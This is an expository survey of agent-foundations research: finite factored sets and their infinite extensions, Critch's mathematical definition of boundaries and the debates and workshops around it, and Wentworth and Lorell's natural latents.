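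In factored sets, all this becomes a single statement of conditional orthogonality: once we know what the team does, we learn nothing more about the world from what the member did. This version is symmetric, so swapping the member and the world doesn't change whether it holds. Garrabrant acknowledged on the AXRP podcast that the translation may lose something, since the original was not symmetric. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggested restricting which partitions count as agents. Garrabrant saw no good reason to, though he said he felt more confused about how to define an agent than he had before factored sets. The 2021 paper's discussion of embedded agency redefines observation but offers no counterpart to control.

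With factored sets, one can also ask what would have happened otherwise by replacing the values of some factors and keeping the rest. This works for the first coin but not for the match, because flipping either coin would turn a match into a mismatch. Garrabrant calls a variable "counterfactable" if it contains all the information in its history, as the first coin does and the match does not. LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets*, an index of posts on the subject, includes a March 2022 question from Chris van Merwijk about what corresponds to Pearl's "do" operator, which sets a variable by intervention. Counterfactability at least partly answers his question.

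Despite these parallels, the 2021 paper translates ideas from frames into factored sets without depending on the earlier theory. If that theory were removed, the paper would lose only a short comparison and the motivation for some of its later definitions. Garrabrant hoped to carry over more of the older work, and in a later reply to Critch he said he cared more about developing factored sets than frames.

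Kumar's work, by contrast, depends on Garrabrant's. According to the annotated transcript of Garrabrant's talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Kumar was formalising its results in HOL, a computer system for checking proofs, as he had done for Cartesian frames.

### Infinitely many possibilities

The 2021 theory covers only finite sets. Garrabrant wanted to extend it to infinitely many factors mainly because that might allow continuous time, and with it applications to physics. The difficulty shows up when we ask whether an infinite sequence of coin flips contains only finitely many heads. Changing the first million flips cannot affect the answer, so the later flips are enough to determine it. The same is true for any finite number of initial flips, so no single flip belongs to every set that determines the answer. If we define the question's history as the flips common to all those sets, the history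 is empty, and the question counts as orthogonal to itself even though it has two possible answers.

Garrabrant listed three possible definitions for the infinite case and favoured one that merges the factors into finitely many groups. *Countably Factored Spaces* (Appel, 2021) stays closer to the simple definition above and instead excludes the variables that cause problems. It requires the set of worlds to be a compact metrizable space, which roughly means that the set has a notion of distance and that finitely many patches of any given size can cover it. A variable is acceptable if, after we merge all the worlds that give it the same value, any two of the resulting points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap.

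The endless coin flips form such a space, but the question about finitely many heads fails the test. Changing every flip after the $n$th to tails turns any sequence with infinitely many heads into one with finitely many, and the new sequence gets arbitrarily close to the original as $n$ grows. The two answers therefore have no separate neighbourhoods.

Under this restriction, Appel proves that histories exist even with countably many factors. The proof begins with Garrabrant's argument that if two sets of factors each determine a variable, so do the factors they share. Appel extends this to infinite sequences of shrinking sets, using the fact that acceptable variables behave well at limits. Most of the other definitions and results carry over with little change.

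The exception is the fundamental theorem. Appel could prove only that orthogonality implies independence. The finite proof of the converse relies on properties of polynomials that fail for infinite sums and products. Garrabrant had doubted that the full theorem could hold for arbitrary infinite factored sets. His example was a pair of questions, "are there no heads at all?" and "are they all heads?", which share every factor but are always independent, because one of the two events always has probability zero. Appel's restriction excludes both questions, so the converse may still hold under it. Filan, working independently, proved the whole theorem for countable sets with finitely many factors, with help from the alignment researcher Alex Turner.

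*Countably Factored Spaces* extends Garrabrant's theory and is much less closely related to infra-Bayesianism. Its definitions and its proofs that histories exist use standard topology, including Urysohn's metrization theorem, but no infradistributions or results about them. One of Appel's examples of a suitable space is a space of probability distributions, so the two projects share some mathematical background. The only other connection seems to be that Appel worked on both.

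Matthias Mayer, a coauthor of the 2024 paper, later studied a different infinite case, with finitely many factors that can each take a continuum of values. He found that the product requirement, which works for the two equal coins, is not enough here. His example has two coordinates, each lying between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, so the possible points fill four unit squares. He constructs a variable $Z$ such that each of its values leaves exactly four points, one in each square, at the corners of a rectangle. These four points form a product, so the coordinates are orthogonal given $Z$ by the finite definition.

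Yet under the uniform distribution they are dependent. Each exact value of $Z$ has probability zero, so we condition on $Z$ being within a small error of that value and then shrink the error. This leaves four small patches, which differ in area because $Z$ stretches the squares by different amounts. For the functions Mayer chose, at the centre of the range of $Z$, the areas approach the ratio 16 : 16 : 16 : 15. Independence would require the products of diagonally opposite areas to be equal, but here they are in the ratio 16 × 16 to 16 × 15.

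Mayer also found that a smallest history need not exist. At any single value of $Z$, we can drop the second coordinate from the first coordinate's history and still have a history, because that value almost never occurs. If we drop it at every value, the result is no longer a history. To solve this, Mayer specifies in advance which sets have probability zero and ignores differences on those sets. He also requires conditional independence directly, in place of the product requirement, and lets the history vary with the value of $Z$. He proves that a smallest history then exists and is unique up to the ignored sets.

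This does not conflict with Appel's result when we condition on a rectangular event with positive probability, because the coordinates are independent given the event. But Mayer's $Z$ is continuous, so it passes Appel's test. If we read Appel's half of the theorem as covering conditioning on such variables in the usual probabilistic sense, Mayer's example refutes it. Restricting the variables solved the problem of the empty history but not this one. Neither of Mayer's two posts on the subject mentions Appel's, so the two extensions of Garrabrant's theory developed without any visible link.

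### Variables fixed by other variables

The 2024 paper returns to finite sets, and an example shows why causal graphs cannot handle variables computed from others. Suppose $X$ is a list of thermometer readings, $Y$ is their mean, and $Z$ is the mean plus some independent noise, as when somebody copies it down carelessly. Three things are then true:

- Given the mean, the individual readings say nothing more about the copy.
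- Given the readings, the mean says nothing more about the copy, because it is already known.
- The readings and the mean together do say something about the copy.

No causal graph can represent all three facts. Causal graphs represent independence through d-separation, which obeys the intersection axiom. Under this axiom, if $Y$ blocks every connection between $X$ and $Z$, and $X$ blocks every connection between $Y$ and $Z$, then nothing connects $Z$ to $X$ or $Y$. The third fact contradicts this. The natural graph, with arrows from $X$ to $Y$ and from $Y$ to $Z$, does not represent the second fact.

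A factored space avoids this problem. Garrabrant and colleagues define it as a product of finite sets, and any function on the product counts as a variable. In the example, we can use one factor for each reading and one for the noise. Given the mean, the history of the copy contains only the noise factor and the history of the readings contains only reading factors, so the copy and the readings are orthogonal. Given the readings, the mean is constant, so its history is empty. Without conditioning, the copy's history shares factors with the histories of both the readings and the mean.

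The recipe for turning a causal graph into a factored space gives each variable one factor for every combination of values its direct causes can take. If the graph has a single arrow, from the weather to whether someone carries an umbrella, the three factors are the weather, what the person does if it rains and what the person does if it is sunny. The agent that looks out of the window has the same three factors. The two constructions come from different parts of the theory, and the paper does not mention frames, but in this example a variable's response to its cause has the same form as an agent's response to what it observes.

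The paper's main theorem restates the fundamental theorem of 2021 in new notation and renames orthogonality "structural independence". Soundness means that structural independence implies statistical independence, and completeness is the converse. The paper also proves a stronger form of completeness, which requires statistical independence only throughout some region of distributions, however small. This is enough because the condition for independence is a polynomial equation in the probabilities, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. The result of the first fair coin is independent of whether the two coins match when the second coin is exactly fair, but a slight bias in the second coin breaks this independence, so it does not hold throughout any region.

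According to the paper's contribution statement, Garrabrant conceived the framework. Mayer recast it in its present form, replacing partitions with ordinary random variables, and found what the statement calls a more elegant proof. Magdalena Wache worked out the relationship to causal graphs and wrote most of the paper. Leon Lang developed the explanation of the proof, and Holger Dell gave guidance and edited the text. Mayer and Wache had already written about the subject. The AI Alignment Forum's *Finite Factored Sets* index lists Mayer's *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* and Wache's *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*.

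The 2024 paper depends on only one earlier work in the chain, the 2021 paper. It keeps to finite spaces, so it neither uses nor needs Appel's extension. Its definitions also no longer include the notion of an agent. Garrabrant and colleagues mention agents at the end, suggesting that a theory of causality across levels of abstraction may help to describe systems that act on a model of the consequences of their actions. That was close to Garrabrant's original motive, but the chain has so far produced a theory of independence and time, and its account of agency is still largely the one from 2020 and 2021.

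### Factors, Bayes nets and latent variables

Bostock (2024), in *From Finite Factors to Bayes Nets*, approached the relationship from the opposite direction, starting with diagrams that show which variables share factors and matching each diagram with a set of compatible Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a graph of the kind Pearl uses, read as a statement about which variables are independent. Bostock had hoped to match each diagram with exactly one net, but this was impossible because when two variables share a factor, an arrow in either direction fits equally well. With three variables, there are already 27 ways to draw or omit the arrows, two of which are loops.

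A follow-up, *Finite Factored Sets to Bayes Nets Part 2*, restates this as a pair of mappings between factored sets and Bayes nets, and adds cases that the first post left out. For example, three variables that share no factors correspond to the set of all nets on three variables, since a net with extra arrows is still compatible with independence. Mapping a set of nets to factors and back does not always return the original set.

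Bostock's posts take their subject from factored sets. They also connect to natural abstractions, because their rules for moving between nets, such as "bookkeeping" and re-rooting a chain, have the names that Wentworth and Lorell use in their work on natural latents. The posts probably depend little on that work, because the conditions under which one graph's independences imply another's were already well known. The paper on factored space models, which came out later in 2024, does not cite Bostock, although it also relates factored spaces to graphs.

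A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post on the mathematics of natural latents proposes a three-way relationship between causal models, factored sets and Bayes nets. The commenter suggests that if two variables are functions of independent root variables, the roots they share form a minimal natural latent between them. The commenter thought the proof of the underlying relationship was almost trivial but did not attempt it.

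The comment's suggestion translates only one of the two conditions on a natural latent. Once we know the shared roots, the two variables are independent, since whatever else influences them is separate. But a natural latent must also be recoverable from each variable alone, and shared roots often aren't. In the example of the fair and the two-headed coin, the flips share one root, the choice of coin, and a single flip that lands heads does not reveal which coin it was. Meeting this second condition would require an extra assumption.

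## Agent boundaries restated as frames

In the autumn of 2022, Garrabrant applied his theory to boundaries, a concept from another program. He had read a draft of the mathematical definition that Critch was about to publish, and he restated the idea in terms of frames and factored sets. Each then commented on the other's post, so we can see what each accepted.

### Inside, boundary and environment

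Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) treats the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the future depends on the past only through the present. Each state $W$ contains every detail of the world and splits into four components:

- the viscera $V$, meaning the inside of the living system
- the active boundary $A$, the features that depend mainly on the viscera and that one can read as actions
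- the passive boundary $P$, the features that depend mainly on the environment and that one can read as perceptions
- the environment $E$, meaning everything else

Together the four must account for the whole world without counting anything twice, so $W$ is equivalent to the product $V \times A \times P \times E$. They don't have to be separate regions of space.

In a household, the viscera are whatever the family thinks and does at home. The passive boundary is the letterbox and the doorbell, the active boundary is the notes and lights the family puts in the window, and the environment is the street. The boundary is intact if the street affects the family only through the letterbox and the doorbell, and the family affects the street only through what it puts in the window.

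Critch measures leaks with conditional mutual information. $I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y,Z)$ is the number of bits by which learning $Y$ reduces one's uncertainty about $X$, if one already knows $Z$. Leakage inwards is "infiltration" and leakage outwards is "exfiltration":

$$\text{Infil} = \operatorname{Agg}_t\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfil} = \operatorname{Agg}_t\; I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$$

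$\operatorname{Agg}$ turns the values at different times into a single number, for example by averaging them.

Suppose the neighbours hold a party on half of evenings, at random, and the noise through the wall wakes the family on half of the party nights. The family then wakes on a quarter of nights, so whether it wakes has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Someone who knows whether there was a party still has 1 bit of uncertainty on party nights and none on the others, or 0.5 bits on average. The infiltration is the difference, 0.31 bits a night. If the neighbours can hear the family arguing, the wall also has exfiltration.

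Critch wants a boundary to be an approximate causal separation, but these measures use mutual information, which depends on what usually happens. A causal claim is also about what would happen if something changed. For example, a house with holes in its roof has no infiltration from rain in a town where it never rains. And if the neighbours put a note through the letterbox on every party night, infiltration falls to zero because the passive boundary already contains the information, even though the noise still comes through the wall.

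When both measures are zero, the active and passive boundaries together form a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the inside independent of the outside once their values are known. Critch calls the general case an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because it has separate channels for outgoing and incoming influence.

The last part of the definition uses a decision rule, which takes the current viscera and boundary and gives probabilities for the next viscera and actions. The rule ignores the environment, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Critch reasons that if the next state of the inside has the same probabilities whatever the environment is like, learning about the environment tells you nothing more about that state. A living system must also make choices that keep its rule approximately true, as a family does when it repairs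 the roof. The rule doesn't have to be a good one, because Critch measures only how well it predicts the system. The environment has a matching "situation rule", which works well when exfiltration is low.

Living systems sometimes open their boundaries on purpose. Critch imagines two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, exchanging DNA. Material crosses both membranes, but neither cell violates the other's boundary as long as each one's own decision rule leads it to open up. He speculates that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries, because anyone can describe a boundary in general terms, such as mutual information, without knowing what the other party likes. He writes, "I think there's a theorem here," but doesn't state one.

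### What Critch took from earlier work

The definition depends on Shannon's mutual information and Pearl's causal graphs, both from established fields. The post also cites research on eight alignment problems, such as how to confine an AI system to a "box", but only to explain what the definition is for.

Critch describes his formalism as much like a Cartesian frame extended over time, with Garrabrant's "agent" divided into a boundary and viscera. The extension over time is essential to the comparison. At a single moment, the rows of the frame would be the states of the household and the columns the states of the street. Every cell would hold a different world, as in the table for the agent who hasn't looked out of the window. In Garrabrant's sense, such an agent observes only facts that are always true or always false. News from the street reaches the letterbox at one step and the family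 at the next, so Critch's household can observe the street only across several steps. Critch makes the comparison briefly and doesn't construct the extended frame. His definitions don't use Garrabrant's notions of control and observation, and they don't depend on the comparison.

The closest precedent, Karl Friston's theory of active inference, comes from outside the five programs. It describes living things as systems that act and perceive in ways that keep surprise low. Critch found Friston unclear about what counts as a decision or an action, so he built his own definition from Pearl's graphs. After finishing a second draft, he discovered a 2022 book by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston containing an almost identical four-part division. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) had already credited Friston's literature with characterising "sensory" and "active" variables. A commenter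 also pointed Critch to a 2013 paper with a similar split.

Critch still rejects the book's assumption that organisms minimise free energy, roughly a measure of surprise. He argues that many organisms settle for what is good enough, that they can save energy by cooperating and spend it on their own goals, and that they persist because they keep functioning as decision-makers. He does not attribute the two leakage measures or the self-perpetuating decision rule to anyone.

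Critch also cites Wentworth in the post, as one of many people who have stressed the importance of Markov blankets. He had heard Wentworth present the idea at AI safety meetings. The citation is a courtesy, and Critch then adds that decision theory needs the further split into active and passive parts.

### Dividing objects and factoring states

Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) responds to an early draft of Critch's definition, in which the split between active and passive was not yet central. Garrabrant waited a month for Critch to publish and then posted his reply unedited.

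Garrabrant distinguishes two ways of specifying an agent. We can list the objects that belong to it, or we can say which states it can be in. For example, three light bulbs, each on or off, have eight joint states. If the first bulb is the agent, we have divided the three objects into a group of one and a group of two. We have also factored the eight states into two for the agent times four for the environment. He calls the division of objects a boundary and the factoring of states a frame.

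Every boundary gives a frame, because the states of the whole are the states of one group combined with the states of the other. But not every frame comes from a boundary. Two bulbs have only one boundary, which separates the first bulb from the second, but they have three frames with two factors. As with the two coins, any two of these three questions can serve as the factors: whether the first bulb is on, whether the second is on, and whether they match. The last question is about both bulbs, so the two frames that include it can't come from dividing the bulbs into groups. Three bulbs have three boundaries and 840 frames with two factors.

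Garrabrant usually prefers frames because the world doesn't come already divided into the right objects. We can't point to the atoms that make up a gene, a meme or an algorithm, as we can for Canada. The same difficulty arises for a physical organism whose environment contains predictions of it. He also argues that someone who begins with a list of objects has already solved half the problem of finding boundaries, though he says this argument is weaker than it sounds.

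He adds that we may want to use several frames with no common factorisation behind them. Any two of the frames for the pair of bulbs are an example, because a factorisation behind both would need all three questions as independent factors. That requires eight states, and two bulbs have only four. Garrabrant says finite factored sets were "largely about discovering the one true underlying factorization" and that he no longer expects things to be so simple. He had changed his mind over the previous year, so this doubt probably didn't come from Critch.

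So far everything is either inside or outside, but a membrane has some thickness. Garrabrant treats a thick boundary as belonging to both sides. Put the three bulbs in a row and let the inside be the first two and the outside the last two, so that the middle bulb is the boundary. Each side has four states, which would make 16 combinations, but the two sides must agree about the middle bulb, and only eight combinations do. Once we know the middle bulb, the first and last can vary freely. In general, the set of states $S$ is a union with one piece for each state $b$ of the boundary:

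$$S \cong \bigsqcup_{b \in B} A_b \times E_b$$

Here $A_b$ contains the inside states that fit $b$, and $E_b$ contains the outside states that fit $b$. (In this formula $A$ is the whole agent, not the active boundary.) Any state in $A_b$ can occur with any state in $E_b$, so the inside and the outside are orthogonal given the boundary. In the row of bulbs, given the middle bulb, the history of the inside is the first bulb and the history of the outside is the last. Garrabrant warns that he uses the ideas from factored sets only loosely.

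Critch's division fits this formula. If the world is a product $V \times B \times E$, we can take the inside to be $V$ with $B$ and the outside to be $E$ with $B$. Every state of the boundary then allows the same set of viscera and the same set of environments. Garrabrant's version is more general because the options on each side may vary with the state of the boundary. All this follows directly from the definitions, though neither author states it as a theorem.

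However, the restatement doesn't capture Critch's test of whether a boundary is good. At a single moment, every product $V \times B \times E$ makes the inside and outside orthogonal given the boundary, even if we assign the world's particles to the three groups at random. A household differs from a random collection of particles because its infiltration and exfiltration stay low from one moment to the next.

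Garrabrant chose not to build a clock into his definitions. He thinks that boundaries and time both come down to orthogonality, so a better theory of one should also change how we think about the other. He admits that this isn't very usable advice, and that saying something interesting about boundaries with a simple notion of time is better than saying nothing. His closing remarks are closer to Critch's two measures. He suggests that keeping information in maintains the agent's privacy, and that keeping outside influences from controlling the inside maintains its free will.

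### Terminology and the direction of influence

Critch objected mainly to the vocabulary. He wanted "boundary" to also cover social boundaries, which rarely follow the division of the world into particles. Garrabrant also used four words (partition, boundary, factorisation and frame) for two ideas. Critch proposed "part" for a piece of a partition and "factor" for a piece of a factorisation. A boundary part is then the $b$ in $v \sqcup b \sqcup e$, which divides physical space, and a boundary factor is the $B$ in $V \times B \times E$.

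Garrabrant agreed completely. He said he wasn't happy with any of the language in his post and would mostly use "boundary" for both ideas in future. But he declined Critch's suggestion to rename Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorizations" because he saw little benefit.

They disagreed more about the mathematics. Garrabrant called Critch's post his favourite on LessWrong in the past year, but doubted that a boundary splits neatly into an active and a passive part. Both residents and visitors open a front door, for example. Garrabrant suggested letting the parts overlap. The active part would be the smallest one that carries all the information coming out, and the passive part would be the smallest that carries all the information going in. Critch replied that one could assign each feature to whichever side controlled it more, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing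 credit between contributors. Garrabrant accepted that this gives a definition but doubted that the resulting categories would be natural.

The exchange changed Garrabrant's view of direction. He had thought of a boundary as something that screens off the inside from the outside, a relation that stays the same if the two are swapped. He told Critch that he already knew this was a mistake, but that the post made clear how important the mistake was. In a comment on his own post, he said that it didn't take seriously enough a flaw in factored sets, which can't express "the direction of entanglement". For example, a wall might let in the noise of a party without letting out an argument, and a single symmetric statement can't express that difference.

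A reader then asked whether anything kept Critch's definition from being fully compatible with factored sets, and the thread shows no reply. The 2024 paper on factored space models allows a partial answer, at least for a finite number of states and time steps. A perfect boundary is an ordinary causal graph, with arrows from $V_t$, $A_t$ and $P_t$ to the next viscera and actions, and from $A_t$, $P_t$ and $E_t$ to the next perceptions and environment. The paper's method turns any such graph into a factored space with the same independences. Zero infiltration and zero exfiltration are then two separate statements of orthogonality.

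This answer takes the direction of influence from Critch's time steps, which Garrabrant had hoped to do without. It also can't measure a leak of 0.31 bits, because two histories either share a factor or they don't. The 2024 paper cites none of Critch's posts on boundaries.

### Boundaries that move

Chris Lakin, who posts on LessWrong as Chipmonk, did much to organise the later research. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) gathers work by Critch, Garrabrant, Dalrymple and others. The entry on Wentworth quotes his open questions about boundaries, such as why living things are so modular and whether trained neural networks are too. For Kosoy, the compilation only links to the part of her research agenda about detecting agents. Lakin suspected that finite factored sets were also related but hadn't looked into it. The collection is good evidence that the programs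 share a subject, but only weak evidence that they used one another's results.

In a passage on Mark Miller's work in computer security, Lakin divides an agent's boundary into things that only the agent can observe and things that only the agent can control, like permission to read a file and permission to write to it. Observation and control are also the two main notions in Garrabrant's frames, but Lakin doesn't connect them.

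In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (September 2023), Lakin explained Critch's definition with simpler diagrams. Demski thought Markov blankets were the wrong mathematics, for a reason he credited to Eisenstat. Suppose we divide a field into a grid of small squares, with a variable for the contents of each square at each moment. A grasshopper in the middle jumps away from any noise, so it may land on the left or on the right. We want a blanket, a fixed set of variables that separates the grasshopper from everything else. If the blanket encloses both landing places, it also encloses a patch of empty grass, and if it encloses only one, the grasshopper is sometimes outside. We could start with a variable that represents the grasshopper wherever it goes, but then we would have already found the agent without using a blanket.

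Lakin's *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* records an early version of this objection. Asked whether another framework might work, Demski said none currently did, including Cartesian frames and finite factored sets, but he saw no fundamental reason why suitable mathematics could not exist. Three other alignment researchers told Lakin they didn't understand the criticism and strongly disagreed with it.

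Demski published a longer version of the argument in November 2023. Wentworth replied that it applies only to blankets made of nodes in a causal graph. A blanket can be any variable that makes the inside and the outside independent, including one computed from all the squares, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's skin. Demski accepted the point and withdrew his endorsement of the original argument, but he thought the solution had a drawback. Critch wants a boundary to have inputs and outputs, which are causal notions, and it is hard to see how to recover them if the variables have no connection to a causal graph.

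Garrabrant had made a similar point a year earlier in his comments on Critch's definition, where he wanted to treat the viscera, boundary and environment as features of the world instead of sets of physical nodes. Critch's definition partly does this, since each of its four components is a function of the whole world state. Factored spaces were designed to handle variables computed from other variables, which causal graphs handle badly. Factored space models might therefore give Wentworth's variables some of the causal structure that Demski found missing, but nobody in the exchange suggests this, and the 2024 paper had not yet appeared.

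The philosopher Nave raised a related difficulty in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), which argues that organisms lack stable Markov blankets because they continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries. Wentworth's reply helps here too, because a variable can follow a membrane while its molecules are replaced. It is less clear how to handle a boundary that appears for the first time. A commenter on Critch's post gave the example of a baby, which begins inside its mother and gradually becomes separate. Critch's definition uses the same four functions at every time step, so it has no obvious place for such a change.

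### The 2024 workshops

According to Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions*, Critch, Garrabrant and the mathematician David Jaz Myers all spoke at a summit on applied category theory and AI safety, so they had already had a chance to meet. Topos is a research institute that works on category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. Garrabrant's talk was on finite factored sets. Myers's theory of systems came up again at a later workshop.

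Lakin's *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety* (2023) announced a workshop on boundaries and invited people who knew about active inference, embedded agency or the junctions between biological cells. To prepare, Lakin asked Dalrymple what he wanted from the concept, and they published the conversation as *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* in February 2024. Dalrymple hoped to use boundaries to specify what an AI system must not do. He credited the mathematical details to Critch's part 3a, but called its single clock for the whole world "clearly inadequate" and preferred a partial order of causes, in which some events come neither before nor after others. He thought Garrabrant's view of time was better still and might even turn out to be necessary, but that boundaries would be harder to define in those terms.

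Dalrymple also wanted Critch to formalise boundary protocols. An AI system that protected skin in every case would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour, even if the patient had agreed to the operation. Critch's paramecia pose the same problem. Dalrymple didn't see how to work out the mathematics, but hoped that Critch could with help from others at the workshop.

Lakin reported in a newsletter that April that thirteen people attended the workshop on 10–12 February, including Critch, Garrabrant, Demski and Dalrymple. The writer Scott Alexander gave $40,000 for further projects and workshops. A second event, the five-day Mathematical Boundaries Workshop, took place in April 2024. Many category theorists attended, but few people from the first workshop did.

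The April participants met to discuss boundaries and their violation, but they had trouble agreeing on much simpler words than "boundary". Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries*, an account by one of them, describes how a small group went through a talk by Nathaniel Virgo and wrote down its terms and symbols. Virgo had used $h: E \times A \to E \times A$ to mean an ordinary function between sets of pairs, but each listener was translating it into a different branch of category theory. As a result, they constantly negotiated what "system" and "dynamics" meant.

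The account recommends that the organisers of any later workshop settle the meanings of these words in advance. It proposes using Myers's double categorical systems theory, which starts by giving every system an interface that describes how it can connect to others. An interaction between several interfaces then determines how to join their systems into a larger one. The theory did not yet define state space, time or "part of the system". In 2022, Critch and Garrabrant had disagreed about how to describe parts and time, so the theory would need definitions of both before it could express their question.

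Evan Miyazono, who moderated much of the April workshop, thought that solving the problems raised there might lead far from Critch's formulation. Foresight Institute's *Working Group 3*, from another meeting, considers a more practical route. It compares describing boundaries in terms people can understand with using Markov blankets to find them in correlations.

### An attempt to find agents in data

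The forum's list of incoming links shows little sign that anyone developed Garrabrant's restatement further. It contains ten items that link to *Boundaries vs Frames*, the latest from January 2024. Three are comments, two are copies of a weekly digest, and the other five, judging by their titles, are about AI safety plans or organising research on boundaries. Someone may have used the idea without linking to Garrabrant's post, perhaps in one of the posts that cite only Critch.

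Critch's definition has 23 incoming links, the latest from June 2026. One is from Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), which describes a program that tries to identify which variables belong to an agent, using unlabelled measurements from a simulated world. The program drops variables that hardly change, groups the rest by mutual information and checks whether each group has an approximate Markov blanket. If the check fails, it repeats the process with fewer groups. It then labels the variables in each group that passes as sensory, active or internal.

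In the simulations, agents that shared resources soon merged into one. Solar panels that all responded to sunlight in the same way counted as a single agent, wherever they stood. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but came to think it made sense. The method doesn't yet find agents in real-world data.

Zarncke lists Critch's sequence as related work but takes the test for a blanket from a 2018 paper by Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and others. A system passes if the next state of its inside is independent of the next state of the outside, given the current inside and boundary. Critch asks whether the next inside depends on the *current* outside, which can give a different answer. The family woken by the party has an infiltration of 0.31 bits a night, yet it passes Zarncke's test if parties happen at random, because tonight's bad sleep doesn't help predict tomorrow's party. Zarncke's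 program therefore depends on Friston's line of work, and removing the link to Critch wouldn't change it.

The two most recent links, both from 2026, are to an informal definition of goals for embedded agents and to an essay critical of agent foundations. The essay's author liked Critch's sequence but worried that part 3a turns a metaphor into mathematics and gives an approximate idea more precision than is justified.

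## Natural latents and condensation

Once we know the state of a perfect boundary in Critch's sense, the inside of a system gives us no further information about the outside. A natural latent plays the same role between any two parts of the world, such as distant chunks of a gas, but we must also be able to determine it from either part alone. Wentworth arrived at these conditions in stages. Eisenstat's condensation starts from a different problem, how to file information so that it is easy to look up, and arrives at a very similar idea. In 2026, Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang proved how the two theories are related.

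### Information at a distance

Early work on natural abstractions was about what information one part of the world carries about a distant part. Wentworth's first general answer, the Telephone Theorem, is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. If the message is "yes" or "no" and each player swaps the word one time in ten, the message is right about 55% of the time after ten players and about 51% after twenty, barely better than guessing. But if everyone whispers in the language they heard, the last player still knows which language the first one spoke.

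Information about the first message can't increase from one player to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so the losses must eventually shrink to nothing. Any information that remains after a very long line must pass between players almost perfectly. Wentworth described this remaining information as a deterministic constraint, a quantity that has the same value whichever message in the line we compute it from. For balls bouncing in a box, the total energy is such a quantity.

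In another early result, Wentworth generalised a classical theorem to variables that depend on one another. Koopman, Pitman and Darmois had proved, roughly, that if a summary of fixed size captures everything relevant in any number of independent samples, the samples must come from a particular family of distributions, which includes the bell curve. Information at a distance was still a main topic when Wentworth explained the program on AXRP in May 2022.

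### Two critical reviews

*Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) divides the program into two main claims. The first is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, and the second is a mathematical account of those abstractions in terms of information that many parts of a system carry redundantly. Chan wrote out a formal proof of the Telephone Theorem, and Lang wrote one for the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. The paper also criticises the program's progress, its relevance to alignment and its methods.

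They argued that several key claims lacked theoretical support and that the results didn't cover how a mind would encode an abstraction. They also doubted that the theory was a good way to find out whether different minds converge, and worried that no major empirical tests had followed in the almost two years since Wentworth announced a project to test this.

Wentworth largely conceded the point about theoretical support. He had assumed that deterministic constraints would in practice be low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers would describe them, because things tend to work this way in physics. He said in hindsight that he hadn't shown this and that it was arguably false in general. This matters because the original hypothesis needs a summary much smaller than the system. The Telephone Theorem implies that whatever survives over a distance survives intact, but it doesn't limit how much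 survives. Wentworth was less apologetic about the lack of rigour. He thought that researchers who don't yet know the right formal framework should sketch the argument at the level they do understand.

Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed Wentworth's research in the same year. He had pointed out problems with one technical claim in conversation, and credited Wentworth with seeming to change his mind on the spot. He suspected that the technical claims about natural abstractions had similar problems, but admitted that he couldn't explain them as clearly. His published criticism is therefore an expert's impression, which is harder to answer than the specific objections of Chan and colleagues.

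Lang later became a coauthor of the 2024 paper on factored space models, so a critic of one program had joined work on another.

By the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell had introduced a new framework in *Natural Latents: The Math*. They said it handled approximation well, which they called a major piece missing from the earlier results. The 2025 paper gave complete proofs, but it doesn't claim that natural latents are small or discuss how minds encode them, and it contains no experiment of its own.

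### Mediators and redundant variables

In the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell name the two conditions on a natural latent and treat them separately. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is a mediator if it makes the observed variables independent, as the unknown bias of a die does for its rolls. A variable $\Lambda'$ is redundant if each observed variable alone determines it. In a photograph of a bicycle, for example, one small patch of the frame may be enough to show the bicycle's colour.

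Their central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. The exact case with two observed variables has a short argument. Suppose the redundant variable is $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the mediator, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. The mediator therefore determines $\Lambda'$.

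Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams, which lets them keep track of errors. If the observed variables are independent given $\Lambda$ to within $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits, and each of them determines $\Lambda'$ to within $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

In their worked example, Carol flips a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches, so $\varepsilon_{\text{med}} = 0$. The median is only approximately redundant, because the two medians can differ when the coin is nearly fair. Someone who has seen one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the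 other. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

The error is this size because a thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty in those cases is up to 1 bit. The bound is loose here. Wentworth and Lorell leave tightening it to 0.058 bits as an exercise, and a direct calculation puts the actual uncertainty at about 0.04 bits.

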